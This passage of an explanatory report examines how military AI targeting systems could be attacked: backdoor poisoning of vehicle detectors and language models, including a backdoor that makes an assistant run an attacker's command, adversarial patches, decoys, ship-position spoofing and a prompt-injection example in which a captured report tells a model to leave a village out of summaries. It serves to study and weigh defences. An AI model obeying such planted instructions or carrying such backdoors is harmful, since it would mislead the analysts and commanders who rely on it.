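Attackers cannot solve this problem exactly in practice, because scoring each choice of P would require training a whole model on it with the victim's data and network design. They therefore either run the calculation on a substitute model or skip it and choose a fixed pattern in advance. Both shortcuts depend on guesses about how the victim will train.

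If the attacker only wants a worse model, A can reward any error at all. A backdoor is a narrower goal. For an ordinary image x with the correct label y, the model should still give f(x; w) = y. When the attacker adds the trigger, it should give f(T(x); w) = t, where t is a label of the attacker's choosing, perhaps "fuel truck" for a launcher. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, writes the step that adds the trigger as

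T(x) = x · (1 − m) + p · m

Here p is the trigger pattern, and the mask m equals 1 on the pixels the pattern covers and 0 everywhere else. The formula pastes the pattern onto those pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered images that it labels t. The attacker wants both to be high while poisoning as little of the data as possible, because software and people may inspect the data, as *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes.

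A small experiment shows how differently the two goals affect ordinary test results. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 tiny greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and again on 8,000 pictures of clothing. They first gave random false labels to between 5 and 20 percent of the pictures. This lowered the worst-affected classifier's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, though another classifier, a random forest, hardly changed. They then stamped a white square on the same shares of the pictures and relabelled them all as one class. The backdoor worked on 97 to 100 percent of test pictures with the square, and accuracy on clean pictures never fell by more than 3.3 points. An owner who measured only clean accuracy would have noticed little. However, the trigger was easy to learn because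 the square always covered the same nine pixels in the corner, which are nearly always black in a picture of a digit.

### False labels and true ones

Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor depended on false labels, such as a seven labelled as a zero, which a person can spot by opening the file. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images slightly and leaves every label true. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that the poisoned examples then look correctly labelled to human annotators.

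Suppose an attacker wants tanks to be classified as trucks. They add a faint pattern to correctly labelled pictures of trucks. Because the pattern occurs only on trucks, the model can learn to treat it as evidence for that label. If the attacker later adds the pattern to a picture of a tank, it may outweigh the tank's shape. This is harder than creating a backdoor with false labels. The truck pictures already contain plenty of evidence for the correct label, so the pattern does little to reduce the training error, and the model may never learn it.

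Such attacks have nevertheless become effective on small pictures. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95.72 percent on CIFAR-10, the collection of everyday images used in the RAND study. The attack poisoned 20 pictures, or 0.04 percent of the total, and changed no pixel by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. It needs no substitute model.

A pattern that faint is of limited use against a drone, because the attacker has to add the trigger to the live image as well, and an outsider can't change the pixels in another army's camera feed. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) rule out such attacks as unrealistic because armies protect both their data and their imaging equipment. They consider a visible patch more plausible, since someone can print it and fix it to a tank.

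### Why detectors are harder to poison

A targeting model examining a satellite image works as an object detector, unlike a classifier, which gives one label to the whole image. It has to find every object, draw a box around each one and label each box. An attacker can aim at any of these steps. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on backdoors in detectors that use laser scanners, lists the four variants in BadDet, an attack on image detectors that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. The trigger can make a nonexistent object appear, change the label of one object, change the labels of all the objects in the image, or make an object disappear. Making an object disappear would be the most useful variant to an army hiding its launchers.

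The extra steps also make the attack harder. A detector's training error has one part for the labels and another for the position of the boxes, and poison that affects one may leave the other intact. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, so a trigger meant to hide a launcher has to suppress all of them. The trigger also appears at a different size, angle and place in each photograph, unlike the white square, which was always in the same corner. True labels add to these difficulties, and *Mirage* describes clean-label attacks on detectors as harder to carry out than those with false labels.

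### The TNO experiment

Liezenga and colleagues tested whether BadDet would work on military targets. They found hardly any suitable public data, so they collected 1,456 images from online sources, showing 2,438 objects, each labelled as a civilian car, a military truck or a military tank. They then fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on these images. Both detectors had already been trained on general images.

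They blended a small colourful patch into the top-left corner of some training images and changed their labels to "military truck". They poisoned 30 or 40 percent of the images, and for YOLOv10 also tried 20 percent. At each rate they tested nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. They measured how often the trained detector reported a military truck when the patch was present, and how well it performed on clean images.

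The score for clean images was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real objects that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. If 100 trucks are present and a detector reports 90, of which 80 are real, its precision is 89 percent, its recall is 80 percent and its F1 is 84 percent. A detector that reported every object as a truck would find all the trucks, but its poor precision would lower its F1.

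The table gives the highest success rate at each level of poisoning and the F1 score of the detector with that rate. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector and share poisoned | Highest success rate | F1 on clean images | Average success over nine patch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, none | – | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3, 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% | 21.9% |
| YOLOv3, 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% | 42.6% |
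| YOLOv10, none | – | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10, 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 7.6% |
| YOLOv10, 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv10, 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% | 42.7% |

These are poor results for an attacker. Even with 40 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger worked only about half the time at best, and the detector did its ordinary job so badly that its owners would probably have rejected it. In the original BadDet experiments, attacks on YOLOv3 with 30 percent poisoning succeeded 48.5 and 75.7 percent of the time on two large public image collections.

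The success rates may also overstate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors mistook many clean images for military trucks, often at a similar or higher rate than the images with the patch. A success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if it exceeds the rate of the same error without the trigger. If a detector calls 30 percent of tanks trucks both with and without the patch, the patch has had no effect, and the detector has simply learned from thousands of mislabeled training images to mistake some tanks for trucks.

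The average success rate rose steeply with the share of false labels, and at 40 percent poisoning it was almost identical for the two detectors. It did not vary consistently with patch size, which should matter if the detectors were responding to the patch. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels probably caused most of the errors. If so, the experiment mostly produced damaged detectors, and an enemy could not trigger the errors only for its own vehicles.

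The experiment covered only one of BadDet's four variants and did not test whether a trigger can hide a vehicle from the detector. The researchers added the patches digitally in the corner of the picture, but an enemy can mark only its own truck and can't control where the truck appears in the frame. Most of the photographs showed large, close vehicles from the ground, so they differ considerably from drone images. The researchers call for larger and more realistic military datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions.

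A later experiment suggests that an attacker may need to poison far less than 30 percent of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in YOLOv3, one of the two detectors that TNO attacked. The trigger is an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, which a search for suspicious patches would miss. The attack's success levelled off once the poisoned share passed 0.9 percent, and the detector's performance on clean images stayed stable. The scenes were civilian and the result comes from a particular test video, so it does not show that the same attack would work on tanks seen from the air.

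### The 250-document result

Language models now sort and summarise detections in systems such as Maven, and there is stronger evidence that an outsider could poison a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Larger models received more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per weight.

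The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

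The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet they did about as much damage to both. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models too hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same even as developers collect more and more text from the internet.

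Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a model to switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. There they trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

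The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training a model receives before release. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as leaking data, in one of today's largest models.

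### Why the two results do not conflict

The two studies used similar numbers of poisoned examples, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one found that 250 documents can corrupt a huge language model and the other that poisoning 40 percent of a dataset barely corrupts a vehicle detector. The poisoned share was so large in TNO's study because the dataset had only 1,456 images. Thirty percent of that is 437, and the true figure was lower because the researchers kept some of the images for testing.

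Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, so they could separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. TNO used one collection throughout, so the number and share rose together. Its results can't show whether 400 poisoned images would work equally well among 100,000 clean ones. If they did, the attack would be more dangerous than the table suggests, because so few false labels in a collection that large would hardly affect the F1 score.

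The poisoned share of the training data still affects whether the owner notices the attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how much worse a language model becomes at ordinary text as that share grows, though it does not cover backdoors. An attacker therefore wants enough poisoned examples to teach the trigger but a small enough share to hide the damage. This is easy with a large training set and almost impossible with a small one.

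TNO's attack also had a harder goal. Souly and colleagues needed their models only to produce gibberish, and any gibberish would do. Their trigger phrase appeared nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicted the poisoned documents. TNO needed its detectors to attach one specific wrong label to vehicles that the clean images labelled correctly, so each false label on a tank conflicted with true labels on similar tanks. The training also differed. Souly and colleagues trained their models from scratch, with the poison spread through the whole run, while TNO added its poison in a short final stage of training for pretrained detectors.

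In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave a clearer idea of how much poisoned data an attacker needs for a harder goal, making a language model run the attacker's command on its user's computer. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training that turned the models into working assistants.

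The backdoor's strength depended heavily on the trigger and on the style of the poisoned documents. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, 92.7 percent of the test requests set off the command at least once in 32 tries, compared with 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of symbols. The most effective documents stated the false rule in prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked far less well and would be easier for a filter to find. On a standard set of requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

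A poisoned share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the version with the rare string succeeded on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run. The 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish are therefore a misleading estimate of how many an attacker needs to control what a model does. However, the attack grew stronger with each increase in model size. When the trigger was a file path, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest. The models in military use are much larger than any Hu and colleagues could afford to train.

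The file-path trigger has a plausible military counterpart. An attacker who poisoned a language model for intelligence work could choose the name of a town or an army unit as the trigger. Analysts would type it routinely, so nobody would have to insert a strange phrase at the critical moment. This is an inference from a laboratory experiment on computer commands, which did not test whether poisoning can bias a summary or a ranking of targets.

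### Ways into a military model

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network. He writes that corrupting a widely reused public dataset or model may be enough, because defence agencies often start from public models and adapt them on their own networks. His claim holds only if the poison can get in from outside and still works once it has arrived.

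Public datasets are the most accessible route for poisoning. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would amount to 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common collection of training text. That share of Dolma is more than 1,000 times what the gibberish backdoor needed in the largest model, and more than double what Hu and colleagues used. However, the estimate is an upper limit, and an editing campaign on that scale would attract attention.

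Image collections are harder to poison. To match TNO's 30 percent poisoning rate in MS COCO, a standard public collection of 328,000 images, an attacker would have to plant about 98,000 images with false labels. The 0.9 percent rate in *CIS-BA* would require about 3,000. Collections of military vehicles are much smaller, and TNO assembled its own from images it found online. A state that posted a few hundred doctored photographs of its tanks might supply a large part of the next such collection. But the people who build a collection usually write the labels themselves, so the state would have to rely on clean-label poisoning, the type that works least well on detectors.

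*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison a large part of the training data, or all of it. TNO's researchers, like most people in the field, began with pretrained detectors made by others. If the publisher of those detectors had been hostile, it could have planted a backdoor and tested it thoroughly before release. Hershkovitz stresses that one such poisoned model could reach thousands of systems.

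The attack would still work only if the backdoor survived the military's own training. Hu and colleagues showed that this can happen in language models. Neither TNO nor *CIS-BA* tested whether it happens in detectors, and there is some reason to expect that some backdoors would be lost. Engineers who adapt a detector to new categories normally replace the part that assigns labels, so a backdoor that made the detector label cars as buses may have no effect on a model that labels only tanks and trucks. A backdoor that made objects vanish might be more likely to survive. The attacker would also need the military to choose its model over those of better-known publishers, or would have to infiltrate one of those publishers.

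Outsourced labelling lets an attacker control the labels without controlling the images. According to *Mind the Gap*, workers who curate data or score a model's answers could deliberately introduce backdoors, and the supply chains of commercial models are too poorly documented for a military customer to trace who did the work. Souly and colleagues say adversaries could also infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they add that the feasibility of this is much less studied.

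How much one annotator could poison would depend on how the work is divided. In a team of 50 with equal shares, one corrupt annotator labels 2 percent of the images. That is above the share at which the umbrella backdoor levelled off, but far below any share TNO tested. An annotator who can't edit the images would also need a trigger that already occurs in them. Only a fraction of their 2 percent would contain it, and a colleague who labelled the same images would expose the false labels.

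An enemy that stages battlefield images, by contrast, controls the scene but not the labels. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary might fix patches to buildings or vehicles that it expects the other side to film. If the other side trains its next model on that footage, its own analysts will have unknowingly poisoned the data by labelling the vehicles honestly. The field tool that Whitworth described, which lets units quickly build their own image models, could make this easier. If a unit trained a model on 1,000 local images and 100 of them showed the enemy's marked trucks, 10 percent of the training data would be poisoned.

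This is the only one of these routes with no civilian company or website in the way, and it is also the least tested. TNO described the scenario but did not try it. The enemy can't tell which images the army keeps for training, and analysts who see the same odd mark on 100 trucks will probably ask what it is for. Decoys may be simpler. If analysts mistake inflatable launchers for real ones, they will mislabel the images themselves, and the next model will learn to identify inflatable launchers as real.

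### How well the INSS claim holds up

Hershkovitz and the TNO researchers agree on access. The TNO paper also warns that armies increasingly depend on open datasets and pretrained models because developing everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible. The paper assumes that nobody inspects every image in a large public dataset.

They disagree about whether access is enough. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that BadDet is practical in its present form, since anyone who sampled the data or tested the model on correctly labelled images could notice that a fifth or more of the labels were wrong. An attacker would also need trial and error to find a patch and a poisoning rate that worked, and an outsider could not run those trials on the victim's system unnoticed. The second objection is weaker if the attacker has a similar detector, and both YOLO models are free to download.

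The INSS memorandum offers little direct evidence on this point. Its four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be abusive in 2016, demonstrations that outsiders could tamper with Wikipedia and a large image dataset, a Russian-linked network that placed propaganda where language models might absorb it, and a study of a model for dosing a blood thinner. Only the Russian-linked network resembles a state campaign, and none of the cases affected a targeting model. One of the memorandum's military illustrations, a sticker that made a vision model misread a stop sign, comes from research on untampered models, so it is evidence about evasion rather than poisoning.

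The claim is plausible for the language models in decision-support systems. Hu and colleagues showed that such an attack can pass from web text into a working assistant without any access to the later training, though they used small models and a great many documents. The claim is unproven for image detectors, because none of these experiments combines a low poisoning rate, true labels and a trigger that still works when someone paints it on a vehicle and a drone photographs it from above. An outsider would need roughly that combination. Liezenga and colleagues warn that the danger would grow considerably if the stealthy methods that work on classifiers also worked on detectors. They also propose a way to find patched images before training, which a later section covers along with other checks. Every country that builds on public data is exposed in the same way, and another section discusses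 a proposal that the United States poison rivals' models.

### Dormant backdoors

A backdoor can lie unused for years, so an attacker could plant one in peacetime and leave it until a crisis, when commanders depend on the system most. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and suggests triggers that would occur only in a war: a pattern on the enemy's vehicles, sensor conditions that arise during mobilisation, or a certain kind of radio interference.

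Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. An acceptance test measures how often the model classifies a sample of images correctly. If none of 10,000 test images contains the trigger, the score gives no information about how the model classifies images that do. Adding more images without the trigger doesn't help. Hershkovitz considers satellites especially exposed, because nobody can easily visit the photographed site to check what a model has reported, and a corrupted classifier might go unnoticed for months.

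Waiting is risky for the attacker, however, because each new version of the model could lose the backdoor if the poisoned data dropped out of the training set or clean data gradually weakened its effect. A backdoor in a public model that the military keeps building on would last longer than one in a single batch of field images. The attacker usually can't find out whether the backdoor still works, because testing it on the real system would mean showing the trigger to the enemy's sensors and then somehow learning what the model reported.

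Using the backdoor also exposes it. To hide a missile brigade, an army would have to put the mark on dozens of vehicles at once, where soldiers, spies and satellites would all see it. Once the other side captured a marked launcher, or found one with another sensor, its engineers could photograph it and run the picture through their own model. If the model failed to detect the launcher, they would know the mark was the trigger and could go back to human analysts until they had a clean replacement model. Years of preparation might give the attacker a few days of concealment, which could be worth having at the start of a war.

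## Deceiving an untampered system with false inputs

An army can hide its launchers from an enemy's model without planting a backdoor if it finds a disguise that the model already gets wrong. Evasion and spoofing change only what the sensors record or what the databases take in, so checking the model file won't reveal them.

Researchers have demonstrated evasion many times on computers and less often outdoors. False ship positions are common and well documented. The best-known field example from the war in Ukraine is the tyres that Russia laid on its bombers. The evidence for this example is satellite photographs and an American official's explanation, and it is not publicly known whether the tyres worked.

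### Crossing a decision boundary

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. The "launcher" region meets the "fuel truck" region at a decision boundary, where the two labels score equally. An adversarial input is an image that someone has changed slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, so that it crosses such a boundary. If δ is the change, the attacker looks for

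the smallest δ for which label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

where label(x) is the label with the highest score in f(x; w). The fast gradient sign method, which the RAND study used, is a one-step shortcut.

Small changes to an image can fool a detector because their effects add up. A crude model might score how much an image looks like a launcher by multiplying the brightness of each of its 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding the results. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by 3 of the 255 brightness levels in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total reduction of 10,000 × 3 × 0.001, or 30. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.3. Real detectors are more complex, but the same effect helps explain why a calculated pattern can fool them when ordinary camera noise of the same strength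 does not.

Since the enemy has no access to the camera feed, the pattern has to go on the object itself. Zhang and colleagues begin their RAND study with a famous example from 2018, in which Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle. A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves, so the MIT team calculated theirs for many views at once:

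choose the pattern to maximise the average, over many views t, of log p("rifle" | t(x′))

Here x′ is the patterned turtle, t is a random combination of conditions such as angle, distance and lighting, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to "rifle". The result showed that an adversarial pattern on a solid object can still fool a classifier when the object is photographed with a real camera. It is weaker evidence about targeting, because the researchers knew the classifier's internals and photographed the turtle from close up.

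### Patches on cars

A patch applies the same idea to a printed sheet. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, one of the detectors in the TNO poisoning experiment, after training it on overhead photographs of cars. They had full knowledge of the model and chose the patch P to minimise

S(P) + a · NPS(P) + b · TV(P)

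S is the detector's highest objectness score, meaning its confidence that a box contains an object. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights a and b set how much each penalty counts. Some smoothness made the patch more effective. In one series of tests, the patch cut objectness by 33 percent with no TV penalty, 81 percent with a moderate one, and 47 percent with a penalty so heavy that the patch became almost a single colour.

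The researchers first added patches to the images digitally, in three arrangements, and compared each arrangement with a random pattern of the same shape. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles, draws boxes inaccurately around them or reports vehicles that aren't there. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2.

| Position of the patch | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
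|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 |

A random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the calculated pattern. An army that knew nothing about the enemy's model could therefore get much of the benefit from a brightly printed sheet. Woo and Lee attribute the effect mainly to the calculated patterns, which better fits their other measure, objectness, where the calculated roof pattern caused a 73 percent drop and the random one a 29 percent drop.

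They also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while designing a patch does not make it stronger. The objectness results support this, but the patches designed with simulated weather reduced mean average precision more in all six comparisons, so the question remains open.

In the outdoor tests, the roof patch was a sheet of coated paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. Cameras filmed the cars from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. In the footage from the building, cars with the roof patch kept 20 to 34 percent of their normal objectness score. Strips laid around the car had lowered the score most in the digital test but did worse outdoors, leaving 43 and 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work only in exactly the right position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. In the drone footage, the roof patch left 21 to 75 percent,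 depending on the car and the light.

These outdoor figures may not be new measurements, because the table that contains them cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. Whether a lower score hides a car also depends on the software's reporting threshold. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.95 and the patch leaves 30 percent of that, the score falls to about 0.29. Software that reports only detections above 0.5 would miss the car, but software that reports everything above 0.25 would still detect it. The tests covered only three civilian cars and one fairly old detector.

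### Why patches weaken in the field

In the RAND Jeep test by Zhang and colleagues, the printed patches failed above about 30 metres, half the altitude of Woo and Lee's drone. The two results are hard to compare directly because Woo and Lee reported confidence scores, while the RAND team checked whether the detector drew its box correctly. RAND's detectors were also a poor match for the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

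Distance determines how many pixels the pattern occupies. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the paper sheet on the car roof would take up about four pixels by three, far too few to reproduce the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work from operational distances. A patch that size could not be used for moving vehicles, only for stationary targets, where it would itself attract attention.

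The attacker can't choose the camera's angle, and a roof patch may be barely visible from a low angle. The defender can also run its detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a patch that works at one scale will probably fail at another.

Video gives the defender more chances to detect a patched vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. The gaps between detections could therefore be much longer.

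All of the drone tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which a real enemy would rarely have. The RAND team also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

### RAND's radar and voice tests

Zhang and colleagues studied an imagined contest in which one side hides a valuable object from the other's cameras, synthetic aperture radar and communications interception. This type of radar builds an image from echoes collected along the sensor's path, and it works at night and through vegetation. Paint and paper have little effect on it, but a corner reflector, a cheap device with three metal faces, sends the radar pulse straight back. A reflector only a foot wide can produce an echo bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

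Researchers trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, then added simulated reflectors to the images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 when a reflector sat in the middle of each vehicle, but did not change when the reflectors were scattered at random. Placing reflectors on vehicles requires no knowledge of the model. However, retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56. The other side can also use the bright spots that reflectors create on radar to decide where to send a camera.

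The test for intercepted communications used a program that identifies speakers by their voices, which was right 82 percent of the time on Mandarin recordings. Noise calculated by an adversarial method, too faint for a listener to notice, reduced its accuracy to 70 percent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, because its noise was calculated to fool a program that turns speech into text. It could make that program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but the method required full knowledge of the program and did not work when the recording was transmitted by radio.

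Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because simpler methods are usually cheaper and work better. They make an exception for speech, where newer attacks had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played aloud in quiet rooms. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a more alarming judgment from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, that adversarial attacks are already affecting commercial systems. The two views are compatible because a commercial service often accepts files from anyone, so an attacker can submit altered pixels directly, whereas the enemy in RAND's scenarios needed a pattern that still worked when filmed by a distant camera.

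RAND's conclusion is also limited, because the study dates from 2022 and covers only concealment. RAND left decoys for later work.

### Decoys and the tyres on Russian bombers

A decoy makes a model report a target that isn't there. Armies used dummy tanks and aircraft long before machine learning, and a good dummy deceives the analyst as well as the model, so human review is less likely to catch the error than it is when a model labels a turtle a rifle. Even poor decoys can be useful in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that false detections take up analysts' time and could eventually lead an army to ignore its AI system. The army can respond by training the next model on pictures of the decoys.

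In his Marine Corps thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021) points out that troops are trained to suppress an enemy with gunfire, which doesn't work on autonomous weapons because they feel no fear. He argues that the United States should invest in ways of deceiving the weapons' algorithms instead.

Russia's use of car tyres to cover warplanes is the most-discussed recent attempt at this kind of deception. A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and part of the fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. About a year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tactic by saying that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings (The Defense Post, *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles*, 2024).

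The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Her remark is informed, but she is an American official describing Russian intentions. Her general statement about computer vision also does not establish that the tyres protected any aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, written when the tyres first appeared, called their effectiveness unknown.

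The tyres may not have been meant to fool a targeting model. Oleniak writes in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that they affect an aircraft's heat signature more than its appearance. The Storm Shadow cruise missile, for example, has a thermal camera and compares what it records with a reference image of the target. Rubber warms and cools differently from a wing's metal skin, so a layer of tyres could break up the outline that the missile has to match. This kind of seeker can match images without a machine-learning model.

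Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated 11 Russian strategic bombers on 1 June 2025, according to *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025). The raid would be evidence of whether the tyres work only if it were clear which aircraft had them and how the drones found their targets. A proper test would point the same seeker at the same type of aircraft with and without tyres. Either side could do this in private, which may be why there is so little public evidence.

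### False positions and forged reports

A targeting system that combines many sources also takes in data other than images, such as the identity, position and course that ships broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS exists to prevent collisions and is compulsory for passenger ships and for ships over 300 tons on international voyages. Caldwell explains in *Security or Safety* that the system's openness makes its messages hard to verify. Using a 700-euro AIS set near a port, researchers made a vessel appear where it was not. With newer software, a 30-dollar radio attachment for a personal computer is enough to start broadcasting.

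Some forgers may fake AIS messages without transmitting anything. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels, found fake AIS tracks for warships. Receivers on shore had supposedly picked up all of the messages. Satellites overhead had picked up real civilian ships nearby but none of the warships, so the analyst Bjorn Bergman concluded that nobody had sent the messages by radio. Someone had presumably put them straight into the data that tracking websites collect. A second type of receiver can therefore expose a forgery, although a more careful forger would supply false satellite records too.

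Satellite-navigation spoofing corrupts a ship's position before the ship broadcasts it. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a nearby transmitter that sends stronger counterfeit signals with slightly wrong timing can shift the calculated position by kilometres. The crew then unknowingly broadcasts the false position. An analyst who compares the ship's AIS track with its navigation log will find that they match, because both come from the same spoofed receiver.

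Forged documents and synthetic images can also mislead a targeting system. A generated photograph of a launcher beside a road, a forged delivery note and a few social media posts might look like independent evidence even though one person made them all. Software that counts sources without tracing their origins would treat each forgery as separate confirmation.

Agreement between sensors offers less protection than it seems to, even when nobody forges anything. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and discarded the record of her movement each time. The researchers concluded from the crash that several sensors can fail together and that a majority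 vote among them may not be enough. Even if the failures are independent, an enemy that can fool each of three sensors 30 percent of the time will fool the majority 22 percent of the time.

### Instructions hidden in text

The language models that now sort reports and detections are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An image detector receives only an image, but a language model receives the analyst's request and the documents as one stream of text. Its output is f(u, d; w), where u is the request, d is the documents and w is the model's weights. An attacker can write text in d that the model treats as part of u. For example, a captured report might contain an instruction to leave a certain village out of any summary.

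Developers train language models to follow the user's instructions and ignore any instructions in the documents they process. The model learns this distinction from training, so it can fail on wording that the training did not cover. Ordinary software separates commands from data more strictly.

An attacker can inject instructions without access to the model by putting text into something it will process, such as the social media posts that Maven takes in. The harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, an injected instruction may produce one misleading summary, which an analyst can check against the original. If it can also edit target records or query other databases, the instruction could have effects that don't appear in any text that people read.

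A forged report about a launcher's location can mislead both people and models, but a prompt injection is an instruction addressed to the software, and it looks odd to anyone who opens the document. Prompt injection therefore works best where people have stopped reading the original documents, and armies are handing that reading over to language models. No well-known public case involves a targeting system, so the danger there is an inference from how these models process text.

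### The cost of mixing data

In November 2026 Bresnick and Probasco argued in *Lawfare* that the rise of AI analysis makes corrupting data a military strategy in its own right. A decision-support system generally works better with more data, so armed forces and intelligence services gain by adding commercial and open sources to their own satellites, radars and informants. But they do not control those added sources, and an adversary can reach them. The more data such a system holds, they write, "the more useful it is—and the more exposed". AI also makes forgeries easier to produce, since it can generate synthetic images, false documents and disinformation in bulk.

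An invented example shows how the two effects interact. Suppose 1 percent of the sites on a list hide a launcher. Local people post about a real launcher half the time, and wrongly post about an empty site 1 percent of the time. A post then raises the probability of a launcher from 1 percent to about 34 percent, which makes the feed very useful. If an enemy plants enough false posts to raise the error rate from 1 to 10 percent, a post should raise the probability only to about 5 percent. The feed is now harmful because its owner's software still relies on the old error rate and reports 34 percent.

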